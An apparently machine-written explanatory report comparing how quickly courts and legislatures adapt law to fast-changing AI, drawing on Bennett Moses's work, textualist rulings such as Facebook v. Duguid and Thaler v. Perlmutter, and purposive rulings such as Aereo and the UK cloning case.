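# Courts or legislatures: which adapts the law faster when AI changes quickly?

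## How law falls behind a technology, and how to time the response

Law adapts to a new technology when courts apply existing rules to it or legislatures write new ones. Courts work one dispute at a time, interpreting old statutes and extending rules that earlier judges made. Legislatures can delegate some of the rule-writing to specialized agencies. AI strains both processes because its abilities change within months, while much of the law that governs it is decades old.

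Copyright is one example. The main American statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, protects "original works of authorship" and initially gives the copyright to the "author," a word Congress didn't define. Suppose someone types one sentence into an image generator and gets back a finished illustration. The author might be the person who typed the sentence, the company that trained the model, or nobody, in which case anyone may copy the picture. No machine could turn a sentence into an illustration in 1976, so Congress had little reason to choose among those answers. A court could choose one now if somebody with a stake in such a picture sued, and Congress could choose one by amending the Act. The Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, could choose one provisionally by deciding what it will register.

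### Who can change the law

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. For a federal statute in the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house vote to overcome a veto. The fifty state legislatures also pass their own statutes. Common law consists of the rules judges have built up case by case, including most of the law on injuries and defective products. Constitutional law takes precedence over both. If Congress disagrees with a court's reading of a federal statute, it can change the rule by passing another statute, which lawyers call an override. It cannot override a ruling based on the Constitution. Changing such a ruling takes either a new Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve.

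A trial court establishes the facts and decides who wins, and its ruling binds only the parties. An appeals court checks whether the trial judge got the law right. Its published rulings are precedent, which lower courts in its territory must follow. A supreme court binds every court below it, though the US Supreme Court chooses its own cases and takes few of them. Each state's highest court usually has the final say on common-law questions, so fifty state courts may each have to settle the same question.

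Agencies get their power from statutes. When a legislature delegates, it sets a general goal, such as safe vehicle design, and leaves the details to an agency with engineers on its staff. The agency can then revise those details without a new statute.

When technology changes, a common law rule can be much easier to adapt than a statute. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) imagines a rule that makes the driver of a horse-drawn carriage pay for injuring a pedestrian, even if the driver wasn't careless. If the rule is in a statute, it probably doesn't cover cars, because no judge can comfortably read "horse" to mean an engine. If it comes from a precedent, a judge can conclude that its purpose was to protect pedestrians from fast, heavy vehicles and apply it to cars by analogy. Her real example is a 1995 fertility statute from the Australian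 state of Victoria, which regulated the transfer of an embryo "to the body of a woman." If doctors ever grew embryos in an artificial womb, the whole licensing scheme would not apply to them until Parliament amended it.

Judges also have less freedom to choose a new rule. A legislature can adopt any rule the constitution allows, but a common-law judge has to derive one from existing principles. Two judges of Australia's High Court warned in 1996 that courts cannot "make it up" as they go along.

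### Four kinds of gap

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds, with examples from railroads to in vitro fertilization.

Sometimes people want a rule where none exists, as when vehicles first appeared and there was no traffic law. Courts are poorly placed to fill this gap, because judges do not ban a technology on their own initiative and cannot set up a licensing office. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they should have foreseen and avoided, does apply to new machines from the first day. But it works badly when the harm is spread thinly across the public, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to its cause. It also works badly when safety means balancing many design choices at once, because a lawsuit concentrates on the one feature that hurt the plaintiff. A duty to test a powerful AI model before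 its release has to come from a statute, or from an agency acting under one, because usually no one can sue until the model hurts somebody.

More often a rule exists, but it is unclear how it applies. The new thing may fit no existing category, or it may fit two with conflicting rules. A familiar word may also become ambiguous. Before IVF, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a law about "the mother" needed no further definition. Afterwards these could be two women. "Author" becomes ambiguous in a similar way when computers generate works, which is the problem in the copyright example. Courts can and must settle such questions, because a judge cannot refuse to decide a live dispute on the ground that the law is unclear. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex was complete. The law had one rule for the telephone and another for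 the post, and telex was instant like a call but written like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule, though good lawyers could have argued for the postal one.

A clear rule can also fit a new technology badly. Bennett Moses uses the old classroom example of a sign that forbids vehicles in the park. It would keep out a silent, harmless "bubble car" but let a noisy hover car fly over the flower beds. The fourth problem is obsolescence, where the fact that justified the rule is no longer true. For both misfit and obsolescence, the source of the rule is what matters.

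Judges can change rules that judges made. English common law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land up to the heavens. In 1815 a court refused to treat a board that overhung a neighbor's garden as a trespass, because by that logic a balloonist would trespass on every field he crossed. American courts did something similar when businesses moved their records onto computers. The rule admitted only original entries as evidence, but computers keep overwriting their originals, so many courts changed the rule to admit printouts.

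When a rule is in a statute, its wording limits how far courts can adapt it. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to discriminate against people with a disability, and in 1995 the federal agency in charge of it interpreted this to cover healthy people with a genetic risk of disease. The Supreme Court later relied on the present tense of the verb "limits" in a reading that appeared to exclude them. Congress closed the gap in 2008 with a separate statute on genetic information. California was slower to update its law. A provision of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, even if evidence showed otherwise. Courts were hearing blood-test evidence in paternity suits from the 1930s, but the legislature did not let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980. The American scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1982 that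 judges should be able to strike down outdated statutes as they do outdated precedents. Bennett Moses thinks this remedy goes too far, since few statutes fail in this way and judges can recognize the failure only when a statute's goal is plain.

### The pacing problem, and whether it is one

Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" to describe how technology keeps accelerating while legal institutions do not. In the usual account, legislatures are gridlocked, agencies have become slow to write rules, and lawsuits take a long time, so some new activities fall under outdated rules and others under none.

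AI is an extreme case, and ARC-AGI-3 gives a sense of the scale. It is a set of small computer games without instructions, in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reports that human testers can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the most capable AI models of the time scored 0.26% at the test's launch on March 25, 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups under which that model took the test in September. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. On November 17 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*, a run that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes to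 the adapter setup. Even the lower September score is a jump from almost nothing to well over half in under six months. Few contested lawsuits get to trial that fast, and Congress typically takes years to override a court.

A jump in a test score raises no legal question by itself, and the objection to the pacing problem starts there. Most inventions require no change in the law. Killing someone is murder whatever the weapon, as Bennett Moses points out, and the existing rules of the road apply to new cars. A thief who clones a voice with AI to empty a bank account commits fraud under laws much older than the software. Bennett Moses also distrusts the idea of a race between law and technology, because it implies that someone could measure their positions. Roger Dworkin, whose 1996 book on law and bioethics she draws on, went further. He advised assuming at first that a biomedical advance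 needs no legal response, then trying the common law, and turning to the legislature only for a real problem that the common law demonstrably cannot handle.

This is a good objection to the claim that every advance leaves the law further behind, but a narrower worry remains. Some rules assume that machines cannot do certain things, and the faster machines improve, the sooner those assumptions fail. The lag is therefore best measured by how many rules rely on such assumptions and how long each rule stays in force after its assumption fails. The number of new AI models is a poor measure of it.

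### Three clocks

"Which is faster?" has no single answer, because a legal response has several finishing lines. This report times three of them.

The first answer is the first ruling, statute or regulation that decides a new question anywhere in the jurisdiction. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival (or the first harm it causes) and the legal rule that deals with it. People who use the term often mean the time to the first answer, and most histories of how long it took to pass statutes on past technologies measure the same thing. The settled rule comes when one rule binds the whole jurisdiction and is no longer in serious dispute. Correction time is how long a mistaken or outdated rule stands before something replaces it, counted from the day the rule was made if it was wrong from the start, or from the day the facts changed if it went out of date.

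Even within a single lawsuit, the first ruling can be far from the final one. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and in 1989 gave them to the wife. An appeals court then ordered joint control. In 1992 the state supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the two spouses' interests against each other. Anyone who relied on the first ruling would have been wrong within three years, and the final ruling was binding only in Tennessee.

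In this invented example, courts give a first answer sooner than the legislature but take longer to settle the rule and to revise it. A new kind of AI product starts injuring people in year 0. If the courts respond, a trial judge decides who pays after 18 months, judges elsewhere disagree, and the country's highest court settles the question in year 7. If the legislature responds instead, it passes a statute in year 3, lawyers fight over one clause, and a ruling settles the clause in year 4. In year 10 the technology changes so much that neither rule makes sense any more. The legislature amends its statute in year 13. The courts need a new lawsuit, an appeal, and judges willing to abandon their own precedent, so they don't change their rule until year 18.

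| | Courts | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Settled rule | 7 years | 4 years |
| Correction time | 8 years | 3 years |

In this comparison, courts give a first answer 18 months before legislatures do, but they settle the rule three years later and correct it five years later. For the five and a half years between the courts' first answer and their settled rule, a company selling the product nationwide would face different law in different places. These figures are not forecasts. If a legislature left an outdated rule alone for roughly half a century, as California did with its paternity provision, courts would be faster at correction.

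### Fast answers and good ones

The clocks measure only speed, and a quick rule can be a poor one. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which put a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media so that copyright owners would be paid for perfect copies. Congress acted promptly, but it wrote the Act for the machines it could see at the time. People then did most of their copying on personal computers, which the Act did not cover, and the royalty scheme became almost irrelevant.

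Bennett Moses argues that legislatures should let the courts go first and step in where the results are bad. Judges then deal with the technology as people actually use it, and the rules they make stay easy to adjust. She also thinks courts can be fairer on some questions, such as whether an internet provider should be liable for defamatory posts by its users. Before anyone is defamed, each possible victim has too small a stake to lobby, while the providers are few, organized and well informed, so the legislature mostly hears from them. In court, one victim faces one provider, and each gets the same chance to speak.

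Waiting also has drawbacks. A judge sees one dispute, perhaps an unusual one, and knows only what the parties choose to prove. Any new rule the judge makes also applies to what the parties did before it was announced. A legislature can commission a cost-benefit study and write exceptions and a transition period into the same text. Bennett Moses herself leaves it to the legislature to decide whether to ban a technology whose risks are severe or irreversible, and some people think advanced AI poses such risks.

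She is less worried about the uncertainty during the wait. She says a question that comes up often enough to do real damage will reach a court about as soon as a bill would pass. She gives no timings, and she was writing about Australia, where a single High Court can settle the common law for the whole country. In the United States, which has fifty state supreme courts, courts may give a first answer as soon as she says but take longer to settle the rule.

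Her case for waiting also depends on judges being willing to adapt old rules. If they leave all change to the legislature, the flexibility she values disappears, and the uncertainty lasts until the legislature acts.

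## Textualist interpretation: applying the old words and leaving change to the legislature

Judges who leave change to the legislature usually do so on principle. Textualism means reading a statute by the ordinary meaning its words had when the legislature passed it. Under textualist deference, if those words don't fit a new technology, the judge applies them as written anyway and leaves any updating to the legislature. Justice Elena Kagan once said that, in a way, "we're all textualists now." She took the remark back in a 2022 dissent, saying that her colleagues followed the method only when it suited them, but federal courts still begin most statutory cases with the statute's text.

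### Old meanings and new machines

A textualist judge first works out what a statute's words meant when it was enacted. Justice Antonin Scalia, the method's best-known advocate, looked for the meaning "most in accord with context and ordinary usage" because he thought the members of Congress who voted on the words, and the citizens who had to obey them, most likely understood them that way. His account appears in *W(h)ither Judgment*, a *Cardozo Law Review* essay hostile to textualism. Judges consult dictionaries of the period and look at how Congress used the same word elsewhere in the statute. Some textualists also want judges to search large databases of English to see how people used a phrase.

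A textualist judge works out what a law's words ordinarily meant when it was passed, then asks whether the new thing falls within that meaning. The meaning stays fixed, but it can cover new things. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court interpreted a 1937 law that taxed railroad workers' "money remuneration." It held that the tax didn't apply to stock options, because "money" in 1937 ordinarily meant a medium of exchange and people don't pay for things with stock options. But Justice Neil Gorsuch added that wages sent by electronic transfer would count, even though few employers paid that way in 1937, because an electronic payment is also a medium of exchange.

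Whether an old statute covers a new invention therefore depends largely on how the drafters worded it. A word that names a function, such as "money," covers later inventions that do the same job, but a word that names a mechanism does not cover a machine that does the job in another way.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main American law on robocalls, contains both broad and narrow wording. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice." In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled that these words cover AI-cloned voices. The Act also restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system," or autodialer, which Congress defined by one of its components.

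Even ordinary words can divide textualist judges. Another part of the Act lets people sue if they receive more than one "telephone call" in a year in violation of the do-not-call rules. In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* (July 2026), consumers sued a company that had sent them marketing texts about home sleep tests. As Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026) explains, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a text is not a telephone call. The court cited a 1991 dictionary that defined a telephone as an instrument "for reproducing sounds at a distance," and texts make no sound. It also noted that Congress had written "telephone call or message" in a neighboring definition, so the shorter phrase looked deliberate.

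Months earlier the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had held under a different provision that a text is a "call" because it is an attempt to communicate by telephone. The Seventh Circuit's dictionary defined "call" in almost the same way, and the judges disagreed mainly about how much the word "telephone" narrows that definition. Both rulings may survive, since the two provisions use different words. But each court said it was applying ordinary meaning, and that method doesn't determine how general the old meaning was.

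Dictionaries don't always settle a word's original meaning. In *Wisconsin Central*, Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent cited as many dictionaries as the majority did. Gorsuch replied that Breyer's definitions weren't the ordinary ones in 1937, but *W(h)ither Judgment* objects that Gorsuch cited nothing to prove this.

### Facebook v. Duguid

The definition of an autodialer reached the Supreme Court in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). In 2014 Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, received several texts from Facebook warning him that someone had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser. Facebook said he might have inherited the phone number of a user who had signed up for the alerts. Duguid couldn't stop the texts, so he brought a class action under the part of the Act that forbids calling cell phones with an autodialer without the recipient's consent. Neither side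 disputed that this part covered texts, and the Court assumed that it did without deciding.

Congress had defined an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and dial them. Facebook's system stored the numbers linked to its users' accounts and texted them automatically, but it didn't generate them. Duguid could sue only if the generator phrase applied to "produce" and not to "store," because then a machine that dialed from a stored list would be an autodialer. Federal appeals courts had split three to three on how to read the phrase.

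All nine justices chose the second. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for eight of them, started from the convention that a phrase at the end of a list usually modifies the whole list. If a teacher forbids students to "complete or check" homework using online help sites, she reasoned, nobody would take that as a ban on completing homework at all. She also took the comma before the generator phrase as a sign that the phrase applied to both verbs.

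The rest of the Act fit this reading too. Congress had barred autodialers from calling emergency lines and from tying up several lines of one business at once, both dangers of a machine that dials numbers at random or in sequence. Duguid's reading would have covered nearly every modern cell phone, since a phone can store numbers and dial them. Ordinary owners could have owed $500 or more for each violation.

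Duguid's best textual point was that nobody "stores" numbers with a generator. Sotomayor conceded that the phrase sounded odd in everyday speech, but patents from as early as 1988 described devices that generated numbers and saved them to dial later.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but distrusted the grammatical convention, and he listed ordinary sentences that break it. In one, a woman at a Super Bowl party "ate, drank, and cheered raucously," and only the cheering was raucous. He thought readers mostly interpret such sentences by asking which reading makes sense.

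Duguid also argued that technology had outpaced the Act. He called the number generator "senescent technology" and asked the Court to treat the Act as an "agile tool" by focusing on whether a device could dial without human intervention. Sotomayor answered that his "quarrel is with Congress." The generator, and perhaps the Act, might be senescent, but that didn't entitle the Court to abandon the best reading of the words. She also declined to decide how much automation is too much, since every device needs some human intervention.

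The ruling came seven years after Duguid's first text. It gave the whole country one answer on the generator phrase, though plaintiffs soon tested its limits. In a footnote, the Court had mentioned a device that uses a random number generator to choose the order in which it dials an existing list. A man who had received marketing texts based his case on this kind of system. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *David Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), holding that an autodialer must generate the telephone numbers themselves.

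### What Congress did next

On the day of the ruling, Senator Ed Markey, who had co-written the 1991 Act, and Representative Anna Eshoo promised a bill to "fix the court's error," according to Benesch's *Focus Turns to Congress as Justices Narrow TCPA Liability*. Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) reports that a group of lawmakers including the Republican senator John Thune said they would follow the ruling's effects closely. The Robotext Scam Prevention Act, which could have undone the decision, was pending by July 2022. Another robocall bill, introduced in March 2024, left the definition unchanged until its sponsors added a new one in a later version, according to Mondaq's *TCPA Rules to Change*.

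The latest attempt is the U.S. Senate's *Protecting American Consumers from Robocalls Act* (2026), introduced in April 2026. It would insert the words "or a list of telephone numbers" after the generator phrase, so that a machine dialing from a stored list would count. It went to committee with six sponsors, none of them a Republican. In May 2026, more than five years after *Duguid*, the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) still gave the 1991 definition as the law.

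The delay may have contributed to a rise in automated texts. They averaged 7.3 billion a month in 2021 and reached 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the same Congressional Research Service report. *Duguid* can't explain all of the increase, because from mid-2021 the large phone companies had to authenticate voice calls but not texts, which gave spammers another reason to switch to texts.

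Congress can update this statute when it chooses to. In 2018 it extended the Act's ban on misleading caller ID to text messages, 26 years after people began texting.

### Machines as authors and inventors

The statutory language in *Duguid* was hard to parse, but the courts found the statutes clear when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register AI systems as creators.

In May 2019, Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

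The court read "author" alongside the rest of the Copyright Act and concluded that the provisions, taken together, made sense only if authors were human. Thaler had cited a modern dictionary in which an author is "one that originates or creates something." But under the Act, an author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and a machine can't own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Joint authors must intend to merge their work. Wherever Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as tools. The court didn't make any one of these features essential, since people without children can be authors, and so could married women in the nineteenth century who had no right to own property.

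The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, and the court inferred that Congress adopted this view when it reused the word "author" in 1976. In 1978, a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copyright reached the same conclusion, explaining that a computer was an "inert instrument" that could do only what a person directed. That description fits today's image generators much less well, but under the textualist method, a change in the facts behind a word doesn't change its meaning. The court allowed that people might one day build machines that respond to economic incentives, and it left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

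The patent case was simpler. In 2019 Thaler filed patent applications naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, relied on Congress's 2011 definition of an inventor as the "individual" who invented the thing. The Supreme Court had already held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being.

No American agency or court accepted either claim, so companies in the United States never faced conflicting rules. But the copyright case still took almost six years from application to appellate ruling, and the patent case took about three. When a statute's text is clear, agencies and courts avoid a period of disagreement, but the losing side can still use every stage of review.

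The copyright ruling is also narrower than it sounds. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own, so the court refused to consider his later argument that he was the author because he built and used it. The court stressed that people can register work they make with AI's help. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* leaves open whether typing a sentence into an image generator is enough to make someone the author of the result.

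### Why leave change to Congress?

The most familiar argument for textualism is constitutional. Gorsuch has warned that if judges could give old words new meanings, they would risk amending statutes without the procedure the Constitution requires for passing them. This is a strong objection to a judge replacing a clear rule, but it gives less guidance when the text is ambiguous, because Congress voted for the words and not for either side's reading of them.

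Fair notice is a second reason. People should be able to learn their duties from the published words, especially when each violation costs between $500 and $1,500 and a company may send millions of texts. But people also rely on what agencies and courts have told them. The FCC had treated texts as calls since 2003, and most courts had accepted that reading. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that judges aren't bound by the FCC's interpretations of the Act, and a year later *Steidinger* rejected the FCC's reading, so the 1991 meaning came as a surprise to consumers in the Seventh Circuit.

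Some defenders add that strict reading pushes Congress to act. Cory Andrews of the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that filed a brief in *Duguid*, argues in *The TCPA and Texts* (2026) that judicial "fixes" reduce the incentive to legislate. The bills introduced in the five years after *Duguid* failed, which gives his argument little support. Nourse (2014), in *Overrides*, compares writing an opinion to running up a hill and passing a statute to running up the Alps. She warns judges that calling on Congress to respond does not mean it is likely to do so.

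In *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002), Einer Elhauge of Harvard Law School set out when such pressure might work. He argues that judges should first estimate what the legislature wants. If they can't tell, they should sometimes choose the reading more likely to provoke a legislative response, even if another reading is a slightly better guess. This works only if the losing side can get the legislature's attention. Courts traditionally read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, and Elhauge thinks this makes sense partly because prosecutors can persuade a legislature to widen a crime far more easily than defendants can persuade it to narrow one.

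Elhauge's argument supports textualist deference only when the narrow reading hurts the better-organized side. In *Duguid* it probably hurt the less organized side. The Supreme Court's docket lists briefs from the Chamber of Commerce, Home Depot, Salesforce, insurers and credit unions. Consumer groups, several states and 21 members of Congress also filed, but the people who get unwanted texts are scattered, and each loses little. Had Duguid won, large companies and perhaps every cell phone owner would have demanded a new definition from Congress. If the text had been unclear, Elhauge's test would therefore have favored Duguid, though this would have allowed expensive class actions until Congress responded. The Court thought the text was clear, so on its view the test didn't apply.

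### Do drafters know the courts' rules?

Textualists often defend their rules by arguing that if courts always read words the same way, Congress can choose its words accordingly. Scalia himself called it a "benign fiction" to assume that Congress always has the surrounding body of law in mind. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman tested this assumption in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, published in two parts in 2013 and 2014. They asked 171 questions of 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation, from both parties and both chambers.

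The staff knew some of the courts' rules well, and 82% recognized by name *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But more than half said that drafters rarely or never use dictionaries. The staff generally tried to use a term consistently within one statute but not across all of federal law, which many committees write separately. They also relied heavily on committee reports and other records of a bill's purpose, which many textualists give little weight.

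The reasoning in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and *Steidinger* holds up fairly well, since both courts mostly compared provisions within a single act. Rulings that rely on comparisons across unrelated statutes look much weaker, and Congress overrides them more often. The dictionary result weakens the idea of a shared code, but a textualist can reply that dictionaries are evidence of how the public understood the words, whatever the drafters consulted. The survey came two decades after Congress wrote the robocall law, so it can't show what the drafters knew in 1991.

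*Duguid* shows that the assumption can be shaky. Alito's separate opinion cited scholars who had reported a claim that Scalia, in a 2012 treatise, was the first to propose the end-of-list convention as a rule of interpretation. The majority traced it to a 1920 case, but a drafter in 1991 could easily have missed it.

Drafters can still learn from a ruling, but the pending Senate bill may leave a similar gap. In *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021), the Congressional Research Service warned that a definition tied to a specific technology may need repeated amendment as callers find new equipment. The bill would extend the definition to cover stored lists as well as number generators, but the definition would still depend partly on where the numbers come from. A company whose AI agent looks up each number online just before dialing could argue that it uses neither a generator nor a list,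 and a textualist court would have to take that argument seriously.

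## Purposive and dynamic interpretation: letting courts update old statutes

A purposive judge could rule on that company's AI agent without waiting for Congress, by asking why Congress restricted autodialers in 1991. If Congress wanted to spare people unwanted automated calls, the agent makes the kind of call Congress was trying to stop. If Congress only wanted to keep machines from dialing emergency lines at random, the agent is no threat, because it calls specific people. Both are fair accounts of the Act's purpose, and they lead to opposite rulings.

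Scholars who want judges to update old statutes must address this difficulty. Their proposals differ mainly in how far a judge may go beyond what the legislature wrote or wanted.

### Purpose, present circumstances and outright revision

Purposive interpretation means reading a statute to serve its makers' aim, including in cases they did not foresee. The classic account comes from *The Legal Process*, the course materials Henry Hart and Albert Sacks used at Harvard in the 1950s. Under their approach, a judge first decides what purpose to attribute to the statute, assuming that reasonable legislators were pursuing a reasonable aim unless the evidence shows otherwise. The judge then reads the disputed words to carry out that purpose as well as possible, but may not give them a meaning they cannot have. Some later purposivists let a clear purpose prevail over a seemingly plain meaning.

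In theory, a purposive judge carries out the legislature's orders. But Finnegan (2024) points out in *The Technology Canon* that when the technology is new, the judge has to imagine what legislators would have thought about something they could not conceive of.

Dynamic interpretation lets a statute's meaning change with present circumstances. The American law professor William Eskridge proposed it in a 1987 article and a 1994 book. Under his approach, a judge considers the text, what the enacting legislature expected, and how society and the surrounding law have changed since. A clear text usually decides the case. The vaguer the text and the more the world has changed, the more weight the judge gives to present conditions. Michell (1996) explains in *Just Do It! Eskridge's Critical Pragmatic Theory of Statutory Interpretation* that the result need not be one the enacting legislature would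 have approved. Eskridge also thought that judges already worked this way, and he cited decades of federal rulings on labor injunctions as evidence.

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi goes beyond interpretation and proposes letting judges revise or drop old statutes. A judge could do this if a statute no longer fits the surrounding law, meaning newer statutes, recent precedents and the principles behind them, and probably couldn't win a legislative majority today. The legislature could pass the statute again afterward. A court could also announce that it will act unless the legislature reconsiders the statute.

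Calabresi's reason was that passing any statute is hard, so some old ones survive only because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal them. Some groups also overcome this inertia far more easily than others. Under his approach, a California court could have dropped the 1872 paternity presumption well before the legislature changed it, if the judges found that it no longer fit the rest of the state's family law.

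### Aereo and cable television

A well-known purposive ruling on a new technology is the US Supreme Court's *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). The Copyright Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right to perform their works "publicly," which includes transmitting them "to the public, by means of any device or process." Aereo designed its service to fall outside that definition.

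Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a program, Aereo assigned one antenna to that person alone, saved a separate copy in their folder, and streamed it a few seconds behind the broadcast. Nobody else could receive that stream, so Aereo argued that the performance was private. It also argued that it didn't perform at all, because it only supplied equipment that subscribers operated. The television networks sued in 2012, and two lower courts refused to stop the service while the case went on.

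The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the networks. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, conceded that the Act's language alone didn't make clear when a company "performs" and when it merely supplies equipment, so he turned to the Act's purpose. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which put antennas on hills and ran cables to people's homes, did not perform the programs they carried. Congress rewrote the Act in 1976 largely to reverse those rulings. Aereo did much the same thing as those companies, using its own equipment in a central place to sell people broadcasts almost as they aired.

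The old cable systems transmitted constantly, but Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. Breyer had to explain away this one difference, and he replied that it "means nothing to the subscriber" or to the broadcaster.

He dealt with the private antennas and private copies in a similar way, asking why such behind-the-scenes details should matter given what Congress was trying to do. If they did, any cable company could escape the Act by swapping its equipment. The text also gave him some support, because the Act says that members of the public may receive a performance "at different times," which makes little sense if a performance must be a single transmission. And a person who sends the same message to ten friends in ten separate emails has still transmitted it to all of them.

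Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent relied on a rule that lower courts had applied to automated services. A company is directly liable only if it does something deliberate to the copyrighted work, and that usually depends on who chooses the content. A video-on-demand service is directly liable because it picks its movies, while a copy shop isn't because its customers choose what to copy. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He left open whether the service was legal, because the networks had other claims that the lower courts had yet to decide. If those failed too, he thought it was up to Congress to close the loophole. The majority had given no test for how much a service must resemble cable, and he predicted that its "looks-like-cable-TV" standard would "sow confusion for years."

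Aereo shut down its service three days after the ruling and filed for bankruptcy within five months. The confusion began when Aereo and similar companies made an argument that the majority had practically invited. If they were like cable companies, they argued, they might be entitled to the compulsory license that lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts for a low, government-set fee. Courts disagreed about this argument (Makar, 2016). A federal judge in California accepted it from Aereo's competitor FilmOn in July 2015, according to WilmerHale's *Did Aereo Open the Door to Compulsory Licenses?* (2016).

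The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller* (2017). FilmOn wanted the license to cover any technology. The judges pointed out that Congress had written the public-performance provision in broad terms but had defined "cable system" in detail, and had created separate licenses for satellite companies. Aereo's resemblance to a cable system had brought it under the public-performance provision, but a similar resemblance therefore didn't qualify FilmOn for the cable license. The definition was still ambiguous, so the judges deferred to the Copyright Office, which had long refused to count internet services as cable systems.

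Scalia was partly right, since a question that *Aereo* had stirred up stayed open for nearly three years. But four of the five district courts that the Ninth Circuit listed as ruling on it after *Aereo* gave the same answer. The rule about deliberate conduct also survived, at least in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that *Aereo* had quietly repealed it (EFF, 2017). Most of the uncertainty affected companies that, like FilmOn, retransmitted television.

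The *Aereo* ruling came about two years after the networks sued, while *Duguid* took seven years from the first text message. *Aereo* had an advantage because the networks asked for an immediate order, but its speed shows that a purposive argument doesn't have to slow a case down.

### Statutes that are "always speaking"

British courts routinely update statutes. They treat an Act as "always speaking," applying its words to present conditions, including unforeseen inventions, unless Parliament clearly tied the words to a particular time. The words must still cover the new case. Lord Bingham, then Britain's senior law lord, explained that courts could not apply an old Act about dogs to cats, but could apply it to animals that people came to regard as dogs only after it was passed.

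*Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003) concerned cloned embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a license, and defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete." Scientists later learned to clone without fertilization, by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed the research, argued that the Act didn't cover such embryos and that the regulator therefore had no power to license work on them.

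The High Court agreed on November 15, 2001, which left human cloning unregulated. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. In January 2002 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. As the Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* explains, the judges gave "embryo" its ordinary meaning and read the phrase about fertilization as fixing when legal control begins, not as restricting how an embryo could come into being.

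The Act also contained a ban aimed directly at cloning, which forbade replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The new technique used an egg instead, so, as the Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* points out, the ban strictly speaking didn't cover it. The general word "embryo" could cover the new science, but the ban went out of date because it described one procedure.

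In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023), the UK Supreme Court refused to read "newspapers" in an old tax law as including digital editions. British law charged no value-added tax on newspapers, and News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, sought to recover over £35 million in tax on its digital editions from 2010 to 2016. A tribunal had found that the exemption existed to promote literacy, knowledge and democratic accountability. The judges accepted that this aim might extend to digital editions, but it would extend equally to a rolling online news service, which would not ordinarily be called a newspaper.

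They might still have applied the "always speaking" rule if European law hadn't limited it. That law required courts to read tax exemptions narrowly, and Britain could not widen this one beyond its scope on December 31, 1975. At that time a newspaper was a printed object that people could read without owning a device. Lord Leggatt reached the same result more simply, by asking whether the new thing falls within the meaning of the old word, interpreted in light of the statute's purpose. He thought judges should need to ask only that. Justice Gorsuch reasoned similarly about electronic wages in *Wisconsin Central*, though he put more weight on dictionaries.

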